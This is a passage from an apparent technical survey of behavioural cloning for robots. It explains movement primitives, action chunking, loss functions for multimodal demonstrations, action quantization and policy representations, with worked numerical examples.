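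That controller can only return the car to the planned path. If a cyclist pulls out, the car will keep to the path and hit the cyclist. Robots therefore often combine a slow planner with a fast controller. In a drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the planner produces a new trajectory about 10 times a second and the flight controller runs about 200 times a second.

### Regression on whole trajectories

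Suppose a robot's hand has to move in a straight line to an object s centimetres away. An expert demonstrates the reach once with s = 10 and once with s = 20, and the hand's positions at four evenly spaced times are (0, 4, 9, 10) and (0, 8, 18, 20). Trajectory regression fits the hand's position at each time t with a separate linear function of the distance, xₜ = aₜ + bₜs. Here the functions are 0, 0.4s, 0.9s and s, so the policy predicts (0, 6, 13.5, 15) for an object 15 centimetres away.

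Predicting a whole trajectory for an arm with seven joints over 100 time steps takes 700 outputs, one for each joint at each time step, but any regression method can be used. Osa's knot-tying robot used Gaussian process regression, which gives the most weight to demonstrations whose contexts resemble the new one.

The recordings have to line up in time first. If the hand is halfway through its motion at step 50 in one demonstration and at step 70 in another, step 60 corresponds to a different part of the motion in each. *Dynamic time warping* stretches and compresses the recordings until matching parts have the same time index.

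Plain regression also does nothing to make the path smooth or make it end at the object. With a flexible model and few demonstrations, the path may be jerky and miss the object. Roboticists have therefore designed trajectory representations, called *movement primitives*, with some of these properties built in.

### Dynamic movement primitives

Auke Ijspeert, Stefan Schaal and colleagues introduced *dynamic movement primitives* in 2002. They treat each joint as a weight on a damped spring, with an extra force that shapes the motion:

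T²ẍ = α(β(g − x) − Tẋ) + f.

Here x is the joint's position, ẋ its velocity, ẍ its acceleration and g the goal. T sets the duration, and α and β set the strength of the spring and the damping. Without f, the joint simply moves to g and stops. (With β = α/4, it gets there as fast as it can without overshooting.)

The forcing term f supplies everything else about the shape of the motion:

f = (g − x₀) z Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ(z).

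The starting position is x₀, and z tracks time by falling from 1 towards 0 as z = exp(−at/T), where a is a constant. Each ψᵢ is large during one part of the motion and close to zero elsewhere, and its weight wᵢ sets how hard the force pushes during that part. The force f fades as the motion goes on because it contains the factor z, so the spring always brings the joint to the goal.

Osa and colleagues give the procedure for learning the weights, which needs only one demonstration:

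1. Compute the position, velocity and acceleration at every time step, and take the final position as g.
2. Rearrange the spring equation to find the force that the demonstration required, f_target = T²ẍ − α(β(g − x) − Tẋ).
3. Divide each value by (g − x₀)z to get a list of targets, F.
4. Fit the weights by least squares, w = (ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹ΨᵀF, where each row of Ψ holds the values of all the bumps at one time step.

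This is the same kind of fit as the one for the steering gain k, but with several weights instead of one.

To see what a new goal does to the motion, write x = x₀ + (g − x₀)y, so that y is the fraction of the distance covered. Substituting this into the spring equation and dividing by (g − x₀) gives

T²ÿ = α(β(1 − y) − Tẏ) + z Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ(z).

Neither x₀ nor g appears in the equation for y, so y follows the same curve whatever the goal is. If the expert drew the hand back 2 centimetres before reaching forward 10, a robot with a goal at 20 centimetres draws back 4. A larger T gives the same motion at a lower speed. The goal can change during the run, because the spring pulls towards the current g.

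The same scaling fails when a motion starts and ends at the same value. If a hand lifts a cup over a box and puts it down at its original height, g − x₀ is zero for the height. Step 3 then divides by zero, and the forcing term can't produce any lift, so this motion needs a modified version of the method.

Ijspeert's group used dynamic movement primitives to teach a humanoid robot a tennis swing. A person demonstrated the swing in a suit that measured 35 joint angles 100 times a second. The 30-joint robot then reproduced the swing and adapted it to different target positions.

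### Probabilistic movement primitives

A dynamic movement primitive stores one motion. It doesn't record how much the expert's motions varied, or which parts of them varied together. *Probabilistic movement primitives*, which Alexandros Paraschos and colleagues proposed in 2013, store a distribution over trajectories instead. Each trajectory is a weighted sum of bumps plus noise,

x(t) = ψ(t)ᵀω + ε,

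where ψ(t) lists the values of the bumps at time t, ω lists their weights, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². Least squares gives one weight vector for each demonstration. The mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors then define a Gaussian, p(ω) = N(μ, Σ), and every ω drawn from it produces a trajectory that resembles the demonstrations.

To make the robot pass through a chosen *via-point*, x* at time t, the engineer conditions the Gaussian on that point:

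K = Σψ(σ² + ψᵀΣψ)⁻¹,

μ⁺ = μ + K(x* − ψᵀμ),

Σ⁺ = Σ − KψᵀΣ.

Suppose there are only two weights, the hand's height halfway through the motion and its height at the end. Across the demonstrations, these average 10 and 20 centimetres, each has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2. If the hand must be at exactly 14 centimetres halfway through (so σ² = 0), K is (1, 0.5) and the new means are 14 and 22. The end height rises too because demonstrations with a higher midpoint tended to have a higher end. An engineer who wants the end to stay at 20 can condition on that too.

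If ω includes the weights of every joint, Σ also captures how the joints move together. But estimating a large Σ takes many demonstrations. Seven joints with ten bumps each have 70 weights, while 20 demonstrations can vary in at most 19 independent ways. The method also doesn't guarantee sensible motion far from the data. In the example, a midpoint of 50 centimetres puts the end at 40 centimetres, although no demonstration was similar.

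### Stable motion without a clock

Both kinds of primitive follow a clock, which keeps running if someone holds the arm still for two seconds, unless the engineer has added a way to slow it. A *dynamical system* instead computes a velocity from the current position, ẋ = f(x), so the arm continues from wherever it is. Like a policy that predicts one action at a time, it uses a new observation at every step.

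One way to learn f is *Gaussian mixture regression*. It fits several overlapping Gaussians to the recorded pairs of position and velocity, and then predicts the average velocity for a given position:

f(x) = Σₖ hₖ(x)(Aₖx + bₖ).

Each Gaussian contributes a linear rule, Aₖx + bₖ, and hₖ(x) is the probability that x belongs to that Gaussian. (Sylvain Calinon and colleagues had earlier used the same regression with time as the input, which gives a trajectory.)

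Nothing so far makes the arm end up at the target x*. Mohammad Khansari-Zadeh and Aude Billard added two constraints to the fit in 2011. First, every linear rule must give zero velocity at the target, so bₖ = −Aₖx*. Second, every Aₖ + Aₖᵀ must be negative definite, which means that vᵀ(Aₖ + Aₖᵀ)v is negative for any nonzero v. With v = x − x*, the squared distance to the target then changes at the rate

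Σₖ hₖ(x) vᵀ(Aₖ + Aₖᵀ)v < 0,

so the arm gets closer to the target from any starting point. This guarantee has a price, since an arm that always gets closer can't draw back before a throw. Osa and colleagues note that the method, called SEDS, has nonetheless worked well for catching flying objects.

| Method | Demonstrations | Follows a clock | Guaranteed to stay stable | What an engineer can change |
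|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic movement primitive | one is enough | yes | yes | start, goal and speed |
| Probabilistic movement primitive | several | yes | no | any point on the path |
| SEDS | a few | no | yes | starting point |

A system of this kind normally performs only the task it learned. In *Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks*, Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa (2026) reuse pieces of several tasks that share a workspace. They treat each Gaussian as a point in a graph and search for a path from a new start to a new goal. "Stitching" merges the pieces along that path into one velocity rule, while "chaining" switches between simple rules in sequence, which allows longer and more complicated motions. In one example, a robot performed two new tasks by combining parts of three recorded ones, without retraining. Both methods provably converge to the goal, but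 an arm can reach the goal and still fail the task, for example by spilling a drink.

### Action chunking

Movement primitives suit motions that an engineer can describe by a start, a goal and perhaps a few via-points. Opening a condiment cup is hard to describe this way because the robot has to watch how the cup tips and slides. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tackled such tasks with ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*. ACT and Diffusion Policy, another method from the same year, popularised action chunking in robotics. Earlier policies sometimes predicted several actions but typically executed only the first.

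ACT controls two arms with 14 joint values in total, including the grippers. The network takes four camera images and the current joint positions and predicts the next k sets of target positions, a table of k × 14 numbers. The robot carries them out in order without using new camera images, and then the network predicts the next k. Throughout, controllers in the motors still use feedback on the joint positions to track the targets.

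The demonstrations come from paired arms, one following the other, and the recorded actions are the leading arm's positions. When the following arm presses on something, it lags behind the leading arm, and the size of the gap determines how hard its motors push. Predicting the leading arm's positions therefore preserves some information about force.

With the basic scheme, the robot can jerk every k steps, when a new observation changes the plan. *Temporal ensembling* smooths the motion. The network makes a new prediction at every step, so up to k overlapping chunks contain an action for the present moment, and the robot executes their weighted average. The weights are wᵢ = exp(−m·i), where i = 0 is the oldest prediction. For example, if three chunks predict joint angles of 10, 12 and 14 degrees, from oldest to newest, m = 0 gives 12 degrees and m = 0.5 gives about 11.4. A smaller m makes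 the robot respond faster to new observations.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of chunk length by turning off the averaging (temporal ensembling) and training a separate policy for each length k. They averaged success over two simulated tasks, each with human and with scripted demonstrations. Success rose from 1% at k = 1 to 44% at k = 100, then fell slightly at 200 and 400. Chunking also improved two other methods, so the benefit doesn't depend on ACT's network. Temporal ensembling added much less, 3.3 percentage points for ACT, and worsened the results of a method that retrieves actions directly from the demonstrations.

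### Why acting without looking can help

Surprisingly, a robot can do better when it ignores its cameras while carrying out a chunk of actions. Chunking limits how fast errors grow over a rollout, and it also helps with pauses in the demonstrations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) describe demonstrators who reached a drawer handle, stopped for several steps, and then pulled.

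Suppose the pause lasts ten steps. The ten images look the same, and in nine of them the next action is to stay still. The current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, so a single-step policy that always picks the most common action stays still forever. A policy that predicts 20 actions when the hand arrives can include the whole pause and the pull that follows.

If that is the reason, the robot may not need to execute chunks. Lazzati and colleagues tested "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table shows success rates on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on Tool Hang, a single difficult task.

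| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action, fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action, random delay at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, using old observations was enough to produce the gain from chunking, and executing chunks without interruption added nothing. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay produced only about half of the gain, but a random delay produced most of it. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunking policy learns to predict each action from many earlier moments, and that acting on a mixture of these predictions has the benefits of averaging several models.

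Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested the role of the expert's memory more directly. Their policies received two frames, always predicted 15 actions, and executed between 1 and 15 of them before the next observation. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. When the demonstrations came instead from a scripted or trained expert whose actions depended only on information available to the policy, executing a single action worked best. On a furniture task, they added hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the scripted expert, and executing more actions between observations worked better again. Policies that executed too few hovered over the table leg, aligning repeatedly without picking it up.

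### How long to act before looking again

Executing actions in chunks makes a robot slower to react. ACT's robot runs at 50 steps a second, so with k = 100 and no ensembling it acts for two seconds on one set of images. Its tasks last 8 to 14 seconds, so it observes the scene only four to seven times per run. That would be a serious problem in one of Zeng and colleagues' real-robot tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle, because the robot has to stop as soon as the first pill falls.

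Most policies therefore execute only the first part of each chunk. According to *Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026), the discarded actions closely match the ones the policy predicts from a new observation, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 across four policies. This suggests that the new observation usually changes little. But a high correlation is weak evidence about the rare moments when something unexpected happens and the policy needs to react quickly.

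The best number of actions to execute before replanning also varies within a task, since a robot can safely carry a part across the table without replanning but not insert it. *PACE* (2026) replans at points where the predicted motion slows down. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) keeps the overlapping predictions and picks one at each step. Large models also take time to make each prediction, which limits how often they can replan (*πR²*, 2026).

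Zeng and colleagues prefer to give the policy a longer history, so that it can infer how long it has been waiting. This is risky because policies with access to their own past can learn to copy it, but it worked here when there was enough data. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations of the furniture task, the best policies took 12 to 20 frames as input, executed fewer than four actions at a time, and succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. With only 200 of these demonstrations, long-history policies still did worse when they executed fewer than four actions at a time. On the pill task and another real task, extending the history from two frames to eight improved success and reduced the best number of actions to execute at a time from eight to two.

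### Trajectories that a machine cannot follow

Predicting a path is useful only if the machine can follow it. Most commercial robot arms have a motor for every joint and a good controller, so they can follow almost any reasonably smooth path. An *underactuated* machine has fewer motors than ways of moving, which limits the states it can reach.

The pole on a cart is an example. Its only motor pushes the cart, and a pole of length ℓ at angle θ from upright obeys roughly

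ℓθ̈ = G sin θ − A cos θ,

where A is the cart's acceleration and G is gravity. To hold the pole at a steady 10 degrees, the cart has to accelerate at G tan 10°, or about 1.7 metres per second squared, the whole time. A regression model could easily predict a trajectory in which the cart stands still and the pole leans at 10 degrees, but no sequence of pushes can produce it.

Similar trouble arises when a robot copies a human whose body has different proportions, or tries to repeat a motion faster than its motors allow. The learner then needs a model of what its own machine can do, which an ordinary, or *forward*, dynamics model, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), provides. This model is also fitted by regression, using data from the machine's own movements.

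Suppose the car with weak steering, which shifts by only 0.8u metres, can only take commands u between −1 and 1. It can't follow the expert's path of 2, 1, 0.5, because the first step needs a command of −1.25. With a forward model, the learner can work out that the closest it can get to 1 after one step is 1.2, and that a second command of −0.875 then brings it to 0.5. It can therefore follow 2, 1.2, 0.5 instead.

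*Model-based behavioural cloning* applies this idea to whole distributions of trajectories. Osa and colleagues describe a version by Peter Englert and colleagues from 2013:

1. Fit a Gaussian, q, to the demonstrated states at each time step.
2. Apply random commands to the robot and record what happens.
3. Fit a forward model to the records, using Gaussian process regression.
4. Use the model to predict the distribution of states, p, that a candidate policy would produce.
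5. Adjust the policy to make p as close to q as possible.
6. Run the policy, add the results to the records, and repeat from step 3.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over time steps. For a single quantity with means μ and standard deviations σ, it is

KL(q‖p) = ln(σₚ/σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μₚ)²)/(2σₚ²) − ½.

This is zero when the two Gaussians are the same, and it grows if the robot's average path is wrong or if its paths vary too much or too little.

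The procedure uses a model of how the machine moves and a demonstration from the expert, but it never infers a reward that would explain the expert's actions. It therefore finds the closest copy of the demonstration that the machine can perform, which may not be the best way for that machine to do the task. For example, a weak robot arm can closely copy most of a tennis swing and still miss the ball.

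A forward model also makes cloning less simple, because the robot now needs trial runs. Gaussian processes become too slow with inputs as large as camera images, and contact between soft objects is hard to model by any method. If the robot only has to repeat one trajectory, it can use *iterative learning control*, which needs no forward model. The robot tries to follow the path, measures the error, and shifts its target in the opposite direction. If it aims for a height of 10 centimetres and reaches 8, it aims for 12 next time. The corrections apply only to that trajectory, so the robot has to start again for a new one.

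## What each loss function makes the policy learn

A cloned policy can seldom match every demonstration, because the dataset pairs almost identical inputs with different actions. An expert's actions vary from one attempt to the next, two experts may handle the same situation differently, and the camera may miss whatever made the expert choose one action over another. The loss function determines which compromise between those actions counts as best, whether the policy outputs one action or a whole trajectory.

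### The mean, the median and the full distribution

Let u be the expert's action in some state and a the policy's prediction. The most common loss is the squared error, (u − a)². Its average over the expert's actions in that state has the derivative 2(a − E[u]) with respect to a, so the best prediction is the mean action, E[u].

The absolute loss is |u − a| for expert action u and prediction a. A slightly higher prediction increases the loss on every action below it and reduces the loss by the same amount on every action above it. The two effects balance when half the actions lie on each side, so the best prediction is the median.

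Suppose the car in the lane example is one metre to the right of the centre, and five recordings of this situation contain the commands −0.6, −0.5, −0.5, −0.4 and +2, the last because the driver sneezed. The mean is 0, which leaves the car off-centre, while the median is −0.5, the command the expert's rule gives. Osa and colleagues noted in 2018 that the absolute loss is robust to outliers in this way, but they knew of few imitation studies that used it. The absolute loss has since become common in robotics, and ACT uses it.

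The log loss is for discrete actions. The policy gives each possible action i a probability pᵢ, and the loss is −ln p for the action the expert took. If the expert takes action i with probability qᵢ, the average loss is

−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when every pᵢ equals qᵢ. The best policy under log loss therefore reproduces the expert's full distribution over actions.

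### Two ways round an obstacle

These differences matter most when a situation has several good actions. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and 60% of the demonstrations steer left (−1) while 40% steer right (+1).

| Loss | What the best policy estimates | Output before the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | mean | −0.2 |
| Absolute | median | −1 |
| Log, with two bins | probability of each action | 0.6 left, 0.4 right |

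The policy trained with squared loss steers almost straight ahead, at −0.2, and crashes, although no demonstrator did anything like it. The average squared loss is 0.96 at −0.2 and 1.6 at −1, so −0.2 is the better prediction by this measure even though it leads to a crash. More demonstrations would only make the estimate of −0.2 more precise.

Robot arms have the same problem. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that can reach one point with different joint angles. An arm with two 30-centimetre segments can reach a target 42 centimetres straight ahead with the shoulder at −45° and the elbow at +90°, or with the shoulder at +45° and the elbow at −90°. Averaging the two gives 0° for both joints, so the arm is fully extended and the hand overshoots the target by about 18 centimetres.

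The absolute loss avoids the crash here only because one side has a majority. With an even split, every prediction from −1 to +1 has the same loss, including straight ahead. When an action has several components, the best prediction is the median of each component separately, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, and the combination may be one nobody demonstrated. Suppose a third of drivers pass on the left at 10 metres per second, a third pass on the right at the same speed, and a third stay straight and stop. The median steering is straight ahead and the median speed is 10 metres per second.

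A policy trained with log loss keeps both options but still has to choose between them. If it draws a new sample at every step, it can *dither*. At a high control rate, one step barely moves the car, so the next image looks the same and the policy chooses again with the same odds. Five choices in a row agree in only about 9% of runs (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). In the other runs, the car swerves one way and then the other as it approaches the obstacle. Always taking the most probable action prevents this, but then the car never goes right. Predicting a chunk of actions also helps, because the policy then chooses a side once for several steps. However, temporal ensembling averages chunks, so it can steer the car straight ahead when one chunk goes left and another goes right.

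### Squared loss as maximum likelihood

*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. To connect it with the squared loss, assume that the expert's action is the policy's output plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The negative log-probability of the action u is then

−ln p(u | x) = (u − π(x))²/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²),

where the π in the last term is the number. With σ fixed, only the squared error depends on the policy, so minimising the squared loss maximises the likelihood. (Noise with a sharper peak and heavier tails, the Laplace distribution, gives the absolute loss in the same way.)

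The policy went wrong at the obstacle because it fits a Gaussian, which has one peak, to expert actions that have two. Fitting σ as well doesn't help much. The best Gaussian has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98, and about 38% of the actions drawn from it steer less than half as hard as any demonstrator did.

### Why cloning needs no model of the dynamics

Maximum likelihood also has a meaning for whole runs. Let π_E be the expert's policy and π_θ the learner's, and suppose both control the same machine. The probability of a trajectory under the expert is

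q(τ) = P(x₀) Πₜ π_E(uₜ | xₜ) P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ),

where P(x₀) is the probability of the starting state and the last factor describes the dynamics. The learner's distribution, p_θ(τ), is the same except that π_θ replaces π_E. The KL divergence from the expert's distribution to the learner's is

KL(q‖p_θ) = E_q[ln q(τ) − ln p_θ(τ)]

= E_q[Σₜ ln π_E(uₜ | xₜ)] − E_q[Σₜ ln π_θ(uₜ | xₜ)].

The unknown starting-state probabilities and dynamics appear in both distributions, so they cancel. Two terms remain. The first doesn't depend on θ, and averaging over the demonstrations gives an estimate of the second. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the probability of the recorded actions, which is ordinary cloning. This fits the distribution of entire trajectories, even though the training sum doesn't include the next state.

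The dynamics cancel only if the learner has the same dynamics as the expert. If a weak robot arm copies a strong one, they stay in the formula, which is why model-based cloning has to learn them. The average is over q, so the comparison covers only states the expert visits.

### What the reverse divergence would do

The KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the car at the obstacle can go left, right or straight, and the expert goes left 60% of the time, right 40% and never straight. The table shows what reversing the divergence changes for two imperfect policies.

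| Left, straight, right | KL(expert‖policy) | KL(policy‖expert) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.51 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.36 | infinite |

The forward divergence, which cloning minimises, is infinite if the policy never does something the expert does. It therefore favours the second policy, even though that policy hits the obstacle three times in ten. The reverse divergence favours the policy that always goes left, because it is infinite if the policy does anything the expert never does. Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the expert's distribution exactly, so the direction matters only when no available policy can do so.

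*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argues that the reverse divergence is the right one because one good way of doing a task is usually enough. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also prefers it, accepting less variety in exchange for safer behaviour. But variety is sometimes useful, because a robot arm that has learned only one way to bend its elbow gets stuck when something blocks that movement.

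For trajectories, the reverse divergence is

KL(p_θ‖q) = E_{p_θ}[Σₜ ln π_θ(uₜ | xₜ) − Σₜ ln π_E(uₜ | xₜ)].

The dynamics cancel inside the brackets again, but the average is now over the learner's trajectories, and sampling those requires rollouts or a model of the dynamics. Computing the divergence also requires the probability that the expert would have taken the learner's action in a state the expert may never have visited. Recordings of the expert don't contain that probability. As of 2018, Osa and colleagues knew of no imitation method that minimised this divergence exactly.

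Ke and colleagues approximate the reverse divergence in two ways. One trains the learner by trial against a classifier, as GAIL does, and uses the classifier's output to estimate the missing ratio. The other asks an expert about the states the learner reaches, as DAgger does. In their tests, policies trained with the approximate reverse divergence settled on one of the demonstrated behaviours, while those trained with the forward divergence mixed the behaviours unsafely. Both methods need more than a fixed set of demonstrations, so neither is basic behavioural cloning.

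### Turning movements into tokens

A policy trained with log loss can represent both ways round the obstacle, but log loss needs a list of possible actions, and steering angles and joint positions are continuous. *Action quantization* replaces each continuous action with one from a finite set. ALVINN did this in 1988 with 30 output units for different steering directions. A modern robot model typically divides the range of each action component into 256 bins and predicts a bin the way a language model predicts a word. OpenVLA, a robot model built on a language model, reuses the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary to represent the bins, according to *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

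If a component runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, so using the middle of the bin changes an action by at most 0.004. Finer bins would reduce this error but leave fewer training examples in each bin. Log loss also ignores the distance between bins, so it penalises probability placed on the bin next to the expert's as much as probability placed at the far end of the range.

Fast control also makes binned values harder to learn from. A two-armed robot with 14 action components and 50 steps a second needs 700 tokens for one second of movement, and neighbouring time steps have almost the same values. Copying the previous token therefore already gives a low loss, which leaves little to learn from. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed this in *FAST* by training a small network to draw a smooth curve through four points, using binned values. When they raised the number of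 time steps from 25 to 800 for the same curves, the error grew steeply, until the network only repeated the first value.

Their method, FAST, compresses each chunk before prediction:

1. Scale every action component to a standard range.
2. Rewrite its path over time as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. JPEG compression does the same with images.
3. Multiply the size of each wave by a constant and round it to a whole number, which turns most of the fast waves into zeros.
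4. Put the slow waves first, and merge common sequences of numbers into single tokens.

For example, suppose a joint moves through positions 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The sizes of its four waves are 0.6, −0.45, 0 and −0.03. Multiplying by 10 and rounding gives 6, −4, 0 and 0, and converting these back to positions gives about 0.04, 0.19, 0.41 and 0.56. Two numbers now describe the path almost as well as four did. In a shirt-folding dataset, FAST reduced the 700 tokens per second to 53. Policies trained on plain bins made no progress on that task, while those trained with FAST learned it.

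At run time, a policy using FAST can produce token sequences that don't correspond to any valid movement. Learned codes avoid this by training one network to compress a chunk into a few symbols and another to turn any sequence of symbols back into a movement. But the symbols usually have no natural order, which makes them hard to predict one after another. *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds an order by randomly hiding the end of the code during training, so that the first symbols have to describe the rough shape of the movement and the rest fill in detail. Across more than 20 tasks, policies using its code did better than policies using earlier codes.

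It is less clear whether robots should use tokens at all. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) trained OpenVLA with different kinds of output on the same simulated tasks. Success averaged 90.2% with 256-bin tokens, 95.3% with absolute-loss regression and 95.4% with diffusion, which models a distribution over continuous actions. They attribute the gain over tokens to greater precision. However, their demonstrations used one consistent strategy per task, so the experiment hardly tested the obstacle problem. Datres and colleagues also found that standard simulated benchmarks contain few situations where several actions are valid. In *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026), tokens beat squared-loss regression by 2.7 and 2.2 percentage points in two comparisons, but the targets were latent actions rather than motor commands.

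### What quantization costs over a whole run

Each rounding error is small, but it changes the next state, and the policy then acts from there. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove limits on the total effect. Let n be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from, and ε the average distance between an expert action and its quantized version. With a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the learner's expected total reward J falls short of the expert's, with high probability, by at most about

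H√(log|Π|/n) + H²ε,

up to a constant factor. The first term is the usual bound for log loss without quantization, and it shrinks as the demonstrations accumulate. The second doesn't depend on n at all. Halving the width of the bins halves it, and doubling the length of the run quadruples it.

The proof has two main conditions. Policies must be smooth, meaning that nearby states get nearly the same distribution over actions. The machine must be stable, meaning that the effect of a changed action fades without correction. The car in the lane example is not stable, because a sideways shift stays until someone steers back. An arm whose motors pull it towards commanded positions comes closer to being stable.

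If the expert is deterministic and its actions change slowly enough from one state to the next, plain bins can do better than H²ε. The H² term disappears, and the performance lost to quantization grows only in proportion to H.

Bins limit the error on every possible action, but a learned code may have a low error only on average over the expert's actions, so it can turn two almost identical actions into very different movements. Cao and Xie construct a case in which this average error is as small as one likes, yet the policy loses a fixed amount of reward per step, even with unlimited demonstrations, a stable machine and a smooth expert. They therefore recommend bins over learned codes, and cite FAST as support because it rounds its waves on a regular grid. Their theorem shows that a learned code can fail badly, but not that most do, and *OAT*, a learned code, outperformed FAST in tests by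 OAT's developers.

Cao and Xie also propose a way to reduce the performance loss to Hε that doesn't require smooth policies. The learner fits a model of the dynamics, uses it to simulate a complete run from the starting state, and then executes the simulated actions without observing the real state again. This keeps the policy's inputs close to the expert's data, but it relies on a stable machine and a model that stays accurate over the whole run. Cao and Xie suggest using it for short stretches, much like action chunks. Methods that learn from quantized recordings usually fit each step without using data from later steps. No such method can guarantee a performance loss below about Hε in every case, however many demonstrations it has.

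### When errors matter unequally

All the losses so far treat a millimetre as a millimetre. To a robot putting a peg into a hole, a millimetre means nothing in mid-air and may decide success at the rim. A weighted squared loss,

(u − a)ᵀW(u − a),

lets the engineer make some errors count more. W is a matrix that can give each component of the action its own weight, and it can change during the task.

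If the policy is flexible enough to fit each state separately, weighting the states differently doesn't change what it learns, because the mean is still the best prediction in every state for any positive weights. The weights matter when the policy has to accept a larger error in one place to get a smaller one elsewhere. For example, the lane policy has a single gain for all states, and giving the two records at one metre from the centre ten times the weight of the record at two metres changes that gain from −0.517 to −0.467. Weighting also doesn't help the car at the obstacle, where the weighted mean-squared error is still lowest at −0.2.

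A loss that penalises errors in one direction more than the other changes what the policy learns to predict. Suppose a robot has to choose a height at which to release a glass above a table, and an absolute loss penalises each millimetre too low nine times as heavily as each millimetre too high. The best prediction is then the height that 90% of the demonstrations were below, rather than the median.

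A common way to choose the weights from the data, which Osa and colleagues mention, is to set W to Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the demonstrations. Suppose the expert's hand position varies with a standard deviation of 20 millimetres in mid-air and 0.5 millimetres at the hole. A one-millimetre error then adds (1/20)² = 0.0025 to the loss in mid-air and (1/0.5)² = 4 at the hole, or 1,600 times as much. This method assumes that experts vary less where precision matters more. If an expert always lifted the peg along the same path out of habit, the method would weight errors on that path as heavily as errors at the hole.

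## Policy representations, from linear maps to diffusion models

The loss function determines what an ideal policy would output, but a policy's representation limits how close it can come to that ideal. A lane policy with a single gain can't learn to steer more sharply near a kerb, however many demonstrations it gets. The simplest representations give one action for each input. *Generative policies*, now common in robotics, instead model a distribution over actions, and researchers disagree about whether this is why they work so well.

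### From lookup tables to pretrained networks

The learner in the lane example had three records: (1, −0.5), (2, −1.1) and (−1, 0.4). Suppose the car ends up five metres right of centre, far from any demonstration, where the expert's rule gives −2.5. The last column of the table shows what different representations output there after fitting the same three records.

| Representation | What it can fit | Data needed | Uncertainty | Command at 5 metres |
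|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | any recorded action | examples near every state | none, but distance to the nearest record is a warning | −1.1 |
| Linear map | straight lines | very little | error bars, valid if the rule is linear | −2.58 |
| Decision tree | one constant per region | moderate | spread of examples in each region | −1.1 |
| Locally weighted regression | smooth curves | dense coverage, few inputs | spread of nearby examples | −2.9 |
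| Gaussian process | smooth curves | little, and large datasets are slow | a standard deviation for every output | −0.01 |
| Neural network | almost any function | a lot | none unless the designer adds it | depends on the design and starting weights |
| Pretrained vision-language-action model | almost any function of images and words | little per task, after enormous pretraining | a distribution, if the output is generative | not applicable |

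The linear map comes closest, but only because the expert's rule is linear. The lookup table and the tree repeat the action from the nearest record. Locally weighted regression fits a new line for every input and gives nearby records the most weight, so here it extrapolates from the two records on the right and steers too hard.

The Gaussian process assumes that similar states have similar actions. Five metres out, no recorded state is similar enough to affect the prediction much, so the command returns almost to its default of zero. With settings that suit this example, the standard deviation for that command is about 1, compared with 0.1 at two metres. An engineer can make the car stop or ask for help when this uncertainty is high.

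Decision trees give rules that people can read. Claude Sammut and colleagues used them in 1992 for *Learning to Fly*, a flight-simulator project whose take-off rule held the pitch level once the nose was high enough. For each of the flight's seven stages, they grew one tree for each of four controls (elevators, ailerons, throttle and flaps), 28 in all. Each set of trees was trained on a single pilot because the pilots flew the same course differently. The researchers also paired each action with a slightly earlier state, since pilots take a moment to react.

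These trees had a few meaningful inputs, such as altitude and pitch. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and any single pixel carries little information about how to steer. Neural networks can learn useful combinations of pixels, and even a small network can be enough. According to Osa and colleagues, ALVINN had 30 × 32 inputs, five hidden units and 30 outputs, which makes about 5,000 weights.

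*ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model with 552 billion parameters. Its developers fitted only the action head, the part of the network that outputs actions, to the robot demonstrations. The rest of the network already extracted useful features from images and text.

A flexible network can still work like a lookup table. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that diffusion policies trained on sparse data mostly retrieve actions from their training set.

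### Distributions from tokens and hidden codes

An *autoregressive* policy predicts action tokens one after another, each time taking the earlier tokens as input:

p(u₁, …, u_L | o) = Πⱼ p(uⱼ | o, u₁, …, uⱼ₋₁),

where o is the observation and u₁ to u_L are the tokens of one action or chunk. To act, the policy samples the first token, adds it to the input, samples the second, and so on.

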